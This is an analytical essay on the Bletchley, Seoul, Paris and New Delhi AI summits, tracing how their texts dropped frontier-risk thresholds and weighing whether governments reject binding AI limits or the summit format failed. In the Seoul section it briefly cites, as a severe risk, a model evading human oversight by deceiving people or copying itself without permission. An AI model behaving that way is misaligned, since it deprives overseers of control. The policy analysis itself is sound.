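# Does the retreat of the AI summits count against binding international limits on AI, or only against summit diplomacy?

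## What the four AI summits agreed and what they dropped

Governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) between November 2023 and February 2026. Over that period, their focus moved from the dangers of the most advanced systems to investment and adoption. Does that retreat show that governments will not accept binding international limits on such systems, or only that summits of this kind were a poor way to get them?

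The four summits took place at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each produced at least one declaration, a political statement that governments endorse but that creates no legal duty. In Seoul and New Delhi, AI companies also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no one can enforce. A binding limit would legally require states to stop or cap some AI development, for example by limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Press releases from the summits sometimes blurred the important difference between a promise and a legal duty.

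The early summits were about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the best existing ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, describes a shift from discussing the existential risks of such systems to focusing on AI's practical effects. The summit texts support this account, though the first committed countries to less than its reputation suggests.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

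The British government hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It limited the guest list to 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Twenty-eight states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed the resulting declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand added its name a year later. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), describes the declaration as the first major international one on AI safety that both the US and China signed.

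*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, describes the dangers of AI more strongly than any other summit text. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They were concerned both about people misusing models on purpose and about models not behaving as their makers intended. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

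The governments promised much less than that description suggests. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies across our countries", which meant that each government would make its own policy. The declaration acknowledged that approaches may differ between countries. The governments also resolved to cooperate on frontier risk to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The declaration contains no threshold or cap, and no date for proposing one. It also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a theme that was secondary at Bletchley but later dominated in Paris.

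### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government (2024) counted 28 countries and the European Union as participants and listed three documents that governments agreed there. Leaders issued two of them, a short Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on cooperation in safety science. Only ten states and the European Union signed the declaration, in which they valued the summits as "a high-level forum to advance discussion on AI governance" (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). On the second day, a wider group of ministers issued the third document. The US and the UK signed both the leaders' and the ministers' texts. China signed neither, although its representatives attended the ministerial meetings (MLex, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*, 2024).

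The Seoul summit came closest to setting limits, through separate promises from companies and ministers. Both sets of promises relied on a risk threshold, a stated level of danger above which nobody should develop or release a system without safeguards.

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu AI from China. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists four more that joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government's page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI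 Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows its last additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in full, a company first assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It then names thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them and gives examples of what would count as intolerable. It describes the safeguards that will keep a model below those thresholds and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches them. If no safeguard is enough, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework covering these steps by the summit in France.

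Taken alone, the promise not to develop is a severe limit on AI development. But each company chooses its own threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science advanced, provided they explained the change publicly. A company that broke the promise would face only embarrassment.

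One provision could have made the companies' promise firmer. The companies agreed that their thresholds should take account of input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and should align with any relevant international agreements to which those governments were party. If the ministers' work had led governments to agree on thresholds of their own, outsiders could have judged every company's framework by the same standard.

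The UK government announced that countries had agreed for the first time to "develop shared risk thresholds" for building and releasing frontier AI. The wording they signed is weaker. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers of 27 states and a representative of the European Union wrote that "we plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the French summit. This is far short of an agreement to have thresholds. The statement also never describes the thresholds as "shared", though it uses the word for the ministers' intentions and their understanding of the evidence.

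The ministers also attached no consequence to crossing their threshold, which was to mark the point at which a model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They promised only to try to work out where that point lies, whereas the companies had at least promised to stop if they crossed theirs.

The statement was still the most specific that governments produced at any of the four summits. The ministers described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One was meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers also recognised their own role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, but only "commercially or publicly available" ones, which leaves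 out models that developers keep for internal use. Anyone who wanted to move the summits towards real limits could have started from this text, and the ministers had given themselves about nine months.

### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and made it far larger. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came on 10 and 11 February 2025. France set an agenda of innovation, investment and public benefit, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in private investment for AI in France.

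Discussion of frontier risk continued in Paris, but outside the main programme. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, said that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations arranged talks on company safety frameworks and emerging security threats in hotels around the city. The organisers left discussion of the new International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments had requested at the earlier summits, to a back room. CSIS found that many of the Seoul companies had their frameworks ready by then, but none presented one at the summit itself, and they used the stage to show new products. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the event a "missed opportunity".

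The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) lists priorities such as wider access to AI, its effects on jobs and its use of energy. It never uses the word "frontier", and it uses "risks" only once, about information integrity. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and then wrote that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic drafting, to note something is to record that it exists. The signatories did not reaffirm the commitments, ask how companies were carrying them out or set a new deadline for those that had missed the old one. The statement also omits the threshold proposals that ministers had hoped to have ready for Paris.

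China signed the statement, but the US and the UK did not. The US reportedly objected to the language on multilateralism and inclusivity, while the UK wanted more on global governance and national security. Counts of the signatories vary, though none includes the US or the UK. The statement on the Canadian prime minister's website lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. CSIS gives 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, probably because governments joined at different times.

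### What became of the Seoul promises

The ministers' undertaking produced no identifiable result. In January 2026, almost a year after the proposals were due, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds of the kind the ministers had described, and had to start from those that companies had published for themselves. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a specialist workshop, intolerable-risk thresholds are still an "emerging area", and a stock phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in building a biological weapon lacks the numbers that consistent enforcement would need. Setting thresholds was a hard technical task as well as a political one, which may explain part of the failure. But it does not explain why governments said nothing about the thresholds in Paris, where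 they could have reported partial progress or given themselves more time.

The companies did better. Of the 20 that eventually signed, 12 have published a safety framework, according to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six have published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight failures, and notes that they include all three Chinese signatories but that the problem is not specific to China. Mistral, a French company, also missed the deadline, which was set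 for the Paris summit.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. It found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework two years after promising one, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had partly implemented theirs.

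Publishing a safety framework is easy, and the ones the companies published lack substance. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks and calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at one of its peers would score 51 percent. That is almost three times the median, so the median is a little above 17 percent. They also found it hard to tell from the documents whether a company had kept its commitments. This vagueness goes against what the companies accepted at Seoul, that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

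Companies have retreated further still from the core promise, not to develop a model whose risks they cannot contain. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line, and that some of them now made a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and a reader may want to discount its tone, but the changes are in the companies' own published documents. For Anthropic, the index cites version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. The Seoul text has no exception for competitors' behaviour. A company may argue that it has only let its approach "evolve" and has explained itself in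 public, as the commitments allow. Even so, a promise to stop if others stop too is weaker than the one the companies signed in 2024.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 21 February 2026. Delegates came from over 100 countries, including more than 20 heads of state, and the leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also attended, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. China sent a smaller delegation than it had sent to Paris, perhaps because the dates fell on the Chinese New Year. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, might be a couple of years away. He proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

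None of that reached the declaration. Its seven themes include skills, access, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. The words "frontier", "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the full text (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The closest it comes to those subjects is a section on secure and trusted AI, in which the signatories agreed that understanding "potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". The drafters took care to make clear that nothing in the declaration is an obligation. "Voluntary" occurs ten times in a few pages, three of those times with "non-binding" attached.

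The US, the UK and China all endorsed the Delhi declaration. The US had not become more interested in international rules. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", TIME reported, and endorsing the declaration did not contradict that position.

News reports give different figures for the number of endorsers because more countries joined after the first count. The Indian government announced 88 on 21 February, according to the state broadcaster News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, said these were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The two organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Bangladesh,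 Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list posted by India's embassy in Belgrade has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

Companies also made two promises in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a name that invites comparison with the Seoul commitments. They will analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings, as Fortune (2026) reported, and they will strengthen the testing of models across languages and cultural contexts. The Indian ministry said the usage data was meant to provide evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI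 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

The New Delhi commitments are sensible. A model tested mainly in English may well fail people who speak Hindi or Swahili, and policymakers lack good data on how people use AI at work. But nothing in the commitments could lead a company to hold a model back. Many of the companies that promised in New Delhi to share statistics and widen their tests had promised at Seoul to look for severe risks, state which risks they would not tolerate and stop if they had to. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names among the New Delhi participants the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, and seven companies that had signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul commitments have not been repealed or formally replaced, but the New Delhi commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits'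 efforts on risk.

| Summit | Frontier risk in the governments' texts | Risk thresholds | US signed | UK signed | China signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks, including help with weapons and evasion of human oversight | Companies to set their own; ministers to develop proposals before Paris | Yes | Yes | No |
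| Paris, February 2025 | None | None; signatories "note" the earlier voluntary commitments | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only two that the US, the UK and China all signed. The Bletchley text says the danger from AI might be catastrophic but leaves each government to decide what to do about it. The New Delhi text omits the danger. Governments went further only at Seoul, where they undertook to look for risk thresholds together, but China did not sign that text.

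The Paris and New Delhi summits dropped the voluntary commitments on frontier risk that governments and companies had made at Bletchley and Seoul. This retreat was a real loss, and the ministers' thresholds were probably the largest part of it. But none of the published texts from the four summits contains a binding limit or a plan to negotiate one, so no government there had to accept or refuse a legal duty to restrain AI development.

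## The view that governments will not accept limits on frontier AI

The unwillingness view, the most pessimistic reading of the summit record, holds that governments let frontier risk drop from the agenda at Paris and New Delhi because they do not want binding limits on frontier AI, and that they would reject such limits wherever anyone proposed them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, made a careful case for a similar view in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, published in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on 31 March 2025, seven weeks after the Paris summit ended.

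Leicht's argument relies little on the summits. His essay treats them as one of several international efforts that failed, along with the G7 group of rich democracies and the network of national AI safety institutes, and mostly tries to explain why they all failed. He thinks advocates wrongly treat the problem as one of coordination, as if some arrangement would satisfy every government and they only had to find it. That month, for example, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* had offered the body that set up the global satellite network as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence. Leicht argues that good design cannot help such proposals while governments want incompatible things.

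### Incentives, belief and speed

Leicht begins with the United States, because American companies build most frontier models and no agreement on them would have much effect without it. He argues that the US needs very little from other countries on AI. If Americans wanted stricter rules, Congress or the states could pass them without asking anyone abroad. The US has no regulatory standard to export, and when foreign rules annoy American companies, it prefers threats to negotiation. It does want things from its allies, such as manufacturing, military bases and help with export controls, but those have little to do with how anyone regulates AI. During the Cold War the US made concessions to bring allies into bodies like Intelsat, but Leicht thinks it no longer conducts foreign policy that way.

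He says he is not an expert on China and argues only that a Chinese proposal without strong American backing would fail, because any country that joined would risk losing access to American chips and models. Verification is a further obstacle for both powers. An inspector may need access to the training process or to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to confirm that a company has kept to a limit. Even a lighter scheme might require a state to reveal how much computing power a model took to train. Successful agreements on civil technology have not required governments to share such secrets, so an AI treaty would be more like a disarmament treaty, and those are rare and hard to enforce.

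That leaves the middle powers, and Leicht gives them little chance of restraining Washington and Beijing. They know less about AI than the two governments and have no leverage over either. Washington and Beijing might also read any proposal from the middle powers as a trick to catch up.

Leicht's second argument is that governments disagree about how much AI matters. His evidence is the reaction to a US framework for exporting AI chips that sorted the world into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access. A government that thought computing power vital to its security would have fought over its tier. India should have tried hard to stay out of the second tier, and the European Union should have objected to a tier boundary that ran through the middle of the continent. Leicht saw no such reaction and concluded that foreign ministries were barely aware of developments in AI.

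The third argument is that negotiations take years, and governments will change their minds about AI more than once in that time. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on consumer products. AI became a political issue while the bill was still being negotiated, and ministers and heads of government took over from officials. They judged the bill by its expected effect on the economy and saw little reason to honour compromises the officials had made on regulatory grounds. A treaty process that began with deepfakes and ended with military advantage would have the same problem.

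Only the argument about incentives supports the claim that governments are unwilling to accept limits. The argument about belief, if anything, counts against it, because a foreign ministry that has barely noticed AI cannot have weighed a binding limit and rejected it. The AI Act is an odd example of failure, because it became law, and Leicht says only that it "almost failed".

### Agreement before the danger, and agreement after it

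Leicht's argument is also narrower than his title suggests. He uses *a priori* governance for the institutions, treaties and conditional commitments that states would set up before anyone develops and deploys very powerful AI. He calls a meaningful version of this "nearly impossible". *A posteriori* governance is whatever states agree in reaction to events, and he expects a fair amount of it. Governments might come together in response to a pathogen or cyberattack built with AI, the prospect of superintelligence reaching rogue actors, an arms race that has become too expensive for the countries leading it, or economic disruption severe enough to cause mass migration. His models are the naval treaty of 1922 and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015.

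Agreements of this sort would be narrow, and heads of government would make them at crisis meetings with little time for experts. Leicht worries about this, citing the Treaty of Versailles, where leaders under political pressure ignored expert advice with terrible results. He recommends keeping short, modular proposals "in the drawer" and raising awareness in countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar.

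Leicht thinks governments will accept some limits, but late and one danger at a time, so he does not quite hold the unwillingness view. For anyone who needs a limit in place before superintelligence exists, the two views may have much the same implications.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, reached a similar conclusion a year later. It finds that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, though the response could then be binding. But it also finds that responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic worked best where institutions and monitoring already existed, and that attempts to build them from scratch afterwards are likely to fail. If that is right, agreement after a crisis depends on some institution-building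 before it, and having proposals ready, as Leicht suggests, would be a poor substitute.

By the summer of 2026, US domestic policy had followed the pattern Leicht expected. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview with Leicht, the host Jordan Schneider recalled that the US administration had publicly committed to leaving AI alone. It then intervened heavily after the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model frightened officials. Leicht blamed the overreaction on years of not preparing. The episode suggests that a government's stated opposition to AI rules can give way quickly.

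### Governments that moved together

Evidence that many governments lost interest in frontier risk at about the same time supports the unwillingness view more than a change in one government would, because domestic politics might explain a single case. Jakub Kraus collected much of this evidence for the legal publication Lawfare.

The evidence in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) begins with the G7, whose members produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The code covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. The members' 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety" and focuses mainly on power grids and the risk of missing out on the technology. After the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US then renamed its own institute and gave it the job of guarding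 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. NATO adopted a plan to bring in new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some added risk to move that fast.

Changes to legislation are better evidence than changes of name, because legislation creates duties. The European Commission withdrew a draft directive on liability for AI, and Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act. The UK kept postponing its AI bill. The US Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them. France changed its position earlier. It had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing those rules.

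Kraus also lists exceptions, including joint testing by several of the safety institutes and a first AI dialogue between the UK and China, but considers them increasingly rare. He attributes the shift partly to lobbying, the commercial success of AI and the fear of falling further behind the US and China. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to avoid strict domestic rules, which would slow only its own companies. That reason does not apply to a limit that also slows the leaders, and the government might even welcome one. Kraus shows convincingly that democracies lost interest in restraining themselves, but offers much less evidence about whether they would accept limits that also applied to their rivals. He names the Trump administration as the chief influence on the shift, so the governments did not decide independently, and a dozen of them moving together may amount to far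 fewer than a dozen separate pieces of evidence.

Other analysts are also pessimistic. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment published during the New Delhi summit, calls a global treaty on AI "a distant dream" and says no global agreement can get started without Washington and Beijing. But it also blames the summits' crowded format and sees more hope in smaller meetings, so it only partly supports the view that governments are unwilling. Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* warns that anyone waiting for high-level summits to deliver global governance may wait a long time. In September 2026, before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement in *AI Safety*. After the meeting, García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an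 increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither country means to slow down.

### From a costless statement to a costly treaty

People who draw the pessimistic conclusion from the summits themselves usually rely on an argument from the lesser to the greater. Set out in full, it runs:

1. A declaration on frontier risk costs a government almost nothing, because it creates no legal duty.
2. A binding limit would cost a great deal, because it would hold back a country's own companies and open them to inspection.
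3. A government that refuses the cheap form of restraint will also refuse the costly form.
4. At Paris and New Delhi, governments refused the cheap form.
5. So governments will refuse a binding limit.

The first two premises are sound, but the fourth is less secure than it looks. The only open refusals came from the US and the UK at Paris, and the statement they refused contained no restraint on frontier AI. The argument works only if they found the text too demanding. That is a fair description of the US position. At Paris, the US vice president, JD Vance, said that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*) and wanted "pro-growth AI policies" to come before safety (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The UK, however, complained that the text was too weak. The governments that signed at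 Paris, including China, accepted a statement that committed them to little, and the US and the UK both signed at New Delhi.

The third premise has a more serious fault. It assumes that a treaty differs from a declaration only in demanding more of a government, when a treaty can also secure a rival's restraint. Suppose that *b* is what a government would gain from that restraint, *c* what it would lose by restraining its own developers, and *v* what it would lose by letting inspectors see its secrets. It should accept the treaty if *b* is greater than *c* + *v*. A declaration binds nobody, so it brings none of *b*. A government may therefore refuse a declaration over a trivial drawback, such as an awkward phrase that critics will quote back at it, and still be ready to accept a treaty. Likewise, signing a text that demands nothing is little evidence of willingness to accept limits, so the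 28 states that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration did not thereby show that they would accept a cap.

A defender of this view can reply that treaties often begin as declarations, and that a government that wanted a treaty would take that small first step. This reply is somewhat persuasive about countries that had no other way to start, but much less so about the US and China, which can talk to each other whenever they like. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described them as doing so in September 2026, while Trump rejected guardrails in public. A government's statements about global rules at a summit are weak evidence of what it will discuss with its main rival.

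The summit record alone is therefore not enough to support the argument. There must also be a separate reason to think that *b* is smaller than *c* + *v* for the countries that matter, and Leicht gives one. In the interview with ChinaTalk, he called a narrow pause on frontier development "essentially an asymmetric treaty", because it would stop the US in one of the few areas where it is well ahead of China. The American lead is largely due to better chips. If both countries paused for a few years while China built up its own chip industry, the US would have lost that advantage by the time the race resumed. For the US, *c* would be large and would grow with the length of the pause.

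This argument is stronger than any based on the summits, and it concerns the terms on which the US would accept limits. Leicht said that the US would want broader concessions in return, including limits on China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. He thought these would be extraordinarily hard to verify, and Schneider said flatly that it would not happen. Leicht was more open to a marginal, coordinated slowdown that shifted some computing power from training new models to running existing ones, and reported that many of the AI companies were warming to the idea. The argument is also based only on the American lead. A US government that came to fear losing control of its own systems, or of China's, would put a higher value on *b*, and it could not secure Chinese restraint through domestic law.

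### Whether any government protested

Defenders of the unwillingness view have a stronger argument, which does not depend on which governments signed which documents. At Seoul, ministers made a very modest promise to work on risk thresholds. They let it lapse, and no major government complained. If governments wanted limits and the summit format was the only obstacle, at least one of them should have objected.

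The lists of signatories support this. Of the 27 states whose ministers agreed to the Seoul statement, 21 are on the Canadian government's list of signatories to the Paris AI Action Summit statement, which has no thresholds. The 21 include France, Germany, Japan, India, Canada and South Korea, and the European Union endorsed both texts. The six missing are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' announcement, *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, mentions the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside the network of safety institutes, as though Paris had continued the work of Seoul.

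The protests came from outside government. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". According to CSIS, many civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley expressed extreme disappointment. Among governments, the UK came closest to protesting when it complained about weak language, but it did not mention the thresholds, although it had co-chaired the summit that produced them. No major government appears to have objected publicly to the loss of the thresholds.

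So the defender is right that the silence should lower estimates of how much these governments cared about thresholds. Officials may have objected in private, or kept quiet to spare the French hosts, but if 27 governments had strongly wanted thresholds, at least one would probably have complained publicly. The silence is weaker evidence about the two countries on which a treaty would depend. China had never joined the Seoul agreement, so it had nothing to drop, and the US had changed administrations between the two summits. Most of the governments that stayed silent have few or no frontier developers to restrain. Their indifference is evidence that they would not lead a campaign for a treaty, but it doesn't show whether they would join one that the US and China had already agreed on.

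### What the view predicts elsewhere

If governments object to limits as such, changing the forum should make no difference. We would expect the governments that dropped the thresholds to avoid binding limits at the United Nations, in regional treaties, in bilateral talks and in their own law. Any binding agreement they did sign would probably exempt the companies that build frontier models, or leave those companies free to train whatever they like. The US and China might set up hotlines and exchange safety techniques, which take little effort and restrict neither country, but we would not expect them to agree to a cap. Trump's position in November 2026 fits this view. He was still rejecting global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

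Leicht's version differs in two of its predictions. He says that the US could regulate AI at home if it wanted to, so strict American rules on frontier developers would be consistent with his version but hard to reconcile with a general unwillingness to accept limits. He also expects binding agreements after a serious incident, each aimed at a single danger. A treaty that capped the training of frontier models before any such incident would be strong evidence against both versions.

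## The view that the summits were the wrong place to seek limits

On the venue view, the Paris and New Delhi summits are poor evidence about what limits governments would accept, because nobody designed the series for negotiating limits, or even for carrying promises over from one meeting to the next.

### How the series worked

Many international summits, such as the UN climate conferences, belong to an organisation set up by treaty. The treaty creates a secretariat (a permanent office that prepares meetings and keeps records), which convenes the members under agreed rules. The AI summits had no such organisation. Britain held one, other countries offered to hold more, and each host started largely from scratch.

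The host of each summit set the agenda and decided whom to invite, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). Velasco and colleagues conclude that the focus of each summit "largely followed the host country's national priorities". For Bletchley, the British government invited 28 participants to a day of ministerial talks and a smaller group of leaders to a second day, which produced its own statement on safety testing. Seoul, which Britain co-hosted, kept the same guests and format. France then expected more than 90 countries at its summit.

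Governments also never gave the summit series a mandate to negotiate and agree a text on a stated subject. Velasco and colleagues describe the series as a forum for dialogue and consensus-building, without decision-making authority. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues found in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (April 2026) that, after four summits, the series still had no governing framework, central secretariat or coordinating body, and no system for tracking whether anyone had kept the promises of the previous summit.

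The lack of a secretariat offers a more mundane explanation for the silence over the Seoul thresholds. The ministers had hoped to have proposals ready before Paris, but no official had the job of asking for them. This is only a partial explanation, because any of the 27 governments could have asked. But with a secretariat, the item would probably have been on the agenda unless somebody removed it.

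The loose format also had advantages. Velasco and colleagues think it encouraged governments to take part, and that a head of government will back a summit the host country is free to shape. Stricter rules might have reduced the high-level attention that helped to secure the companies' promises at Seoul.

### What a host gains by changing the subject

Paris is the clearest case of a host using this freedom. Macron announced the €109 billion in private investment the day before the opening. The next day, 70 European companies pledged €150 billion through the EU AI Champions Initiative, alongside €58 billion of public money, according to Torchio (2025) in *The Paris Summit*. Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the main outcome was a successful fundraising campaign for French AI. He added that it was unclear how many years the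 money covered or how it would be spent. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", as Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet reported in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

India did the same on a larger scale. Its government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and another $20 billion for technology ventures, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Fortune put the boost at $200 billion. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the conference and expo, Chatham House reported, and India used the event to show off models trained on Indian data and running on an Indian cloud. IAPS saw a trend of hosts using the summits to attract investment, and Hickok and colleagues compare the summits to trade shows.

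A host country keeps the data centres it attracts but shares the benefit of a risk threshold with the rest of the world, so a president courting the AI industry has little reason to spend a two-day summit asking companies which models they would refuse to release. The summit series had no rule requiring him to do so.

But incentives and loose rules do not fully explain the change. Britain and South Korea presumably wanted investment too, yet they kept frontier risk central to their summits under the same rules, which allowed hosts to drop the subject but did not force them to.

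France did not fully control the Paris statement either. In a RUSI commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the US had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations. He says a leaked draft, circulating by the summit's first morning, made only a cursory allusion to Bletchley's aims. It is hard to tell from outside how far France and the US were each responsible for that omission.

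### A warning from before Paris

Velasco and colleagues published their memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. A preprint appeared only in January 2026, so some readers may think the memo was written in hindsight. Its thirty authors include Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley and was its co-lead negotiator for Seoul, along with researchers from Beijing and Google DeepMind. Some of them had inside knowledge of the summits, but also a stake in presenting the first two as successes.

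They worried that competing initiatives could cause political attention to wane and the summits' focus "to drift". They also said later hosts might know less about AI safety than the early hosts had.

Their main remedy was to split the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI, meaning frontier AI and equally capable specialised systems. They suggested 16 members, including the US, China, the UK, France, India and the European Union, with the leading AI companies taking part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover AI's public benefits and admit many more countries. Political declarations would come mainly from Track 1. France could then have held its sessions on jobs and culture without displacing talks on advanced AI.

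The rest of the advice concerns continuity:

- **Hosting.** Track 1 countries would bid to host, the summit would move between regions, and members would choose each host two years ahead.
- **Agenda.** A Track 1 committee would maintain a roadmap covering several years and set that track's agenda. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, while each host kept control of Track 2.
- **Secretariat.** A small core team would stay on from one summit to the next and work alongside the host's own staff.
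- **Timing.** Summits would be annual, with an interim meeting to check progress on earlier promises.

The memo's plan might not have saved the thresholds. An interim meeting late in 2024 would at least have exposed the lack of proposals, but hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables", so France could still have published a statement without thresholds. The reformed series would also have had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The plan would have kept frontier risk on the agenda, but that falls short of producing limits.

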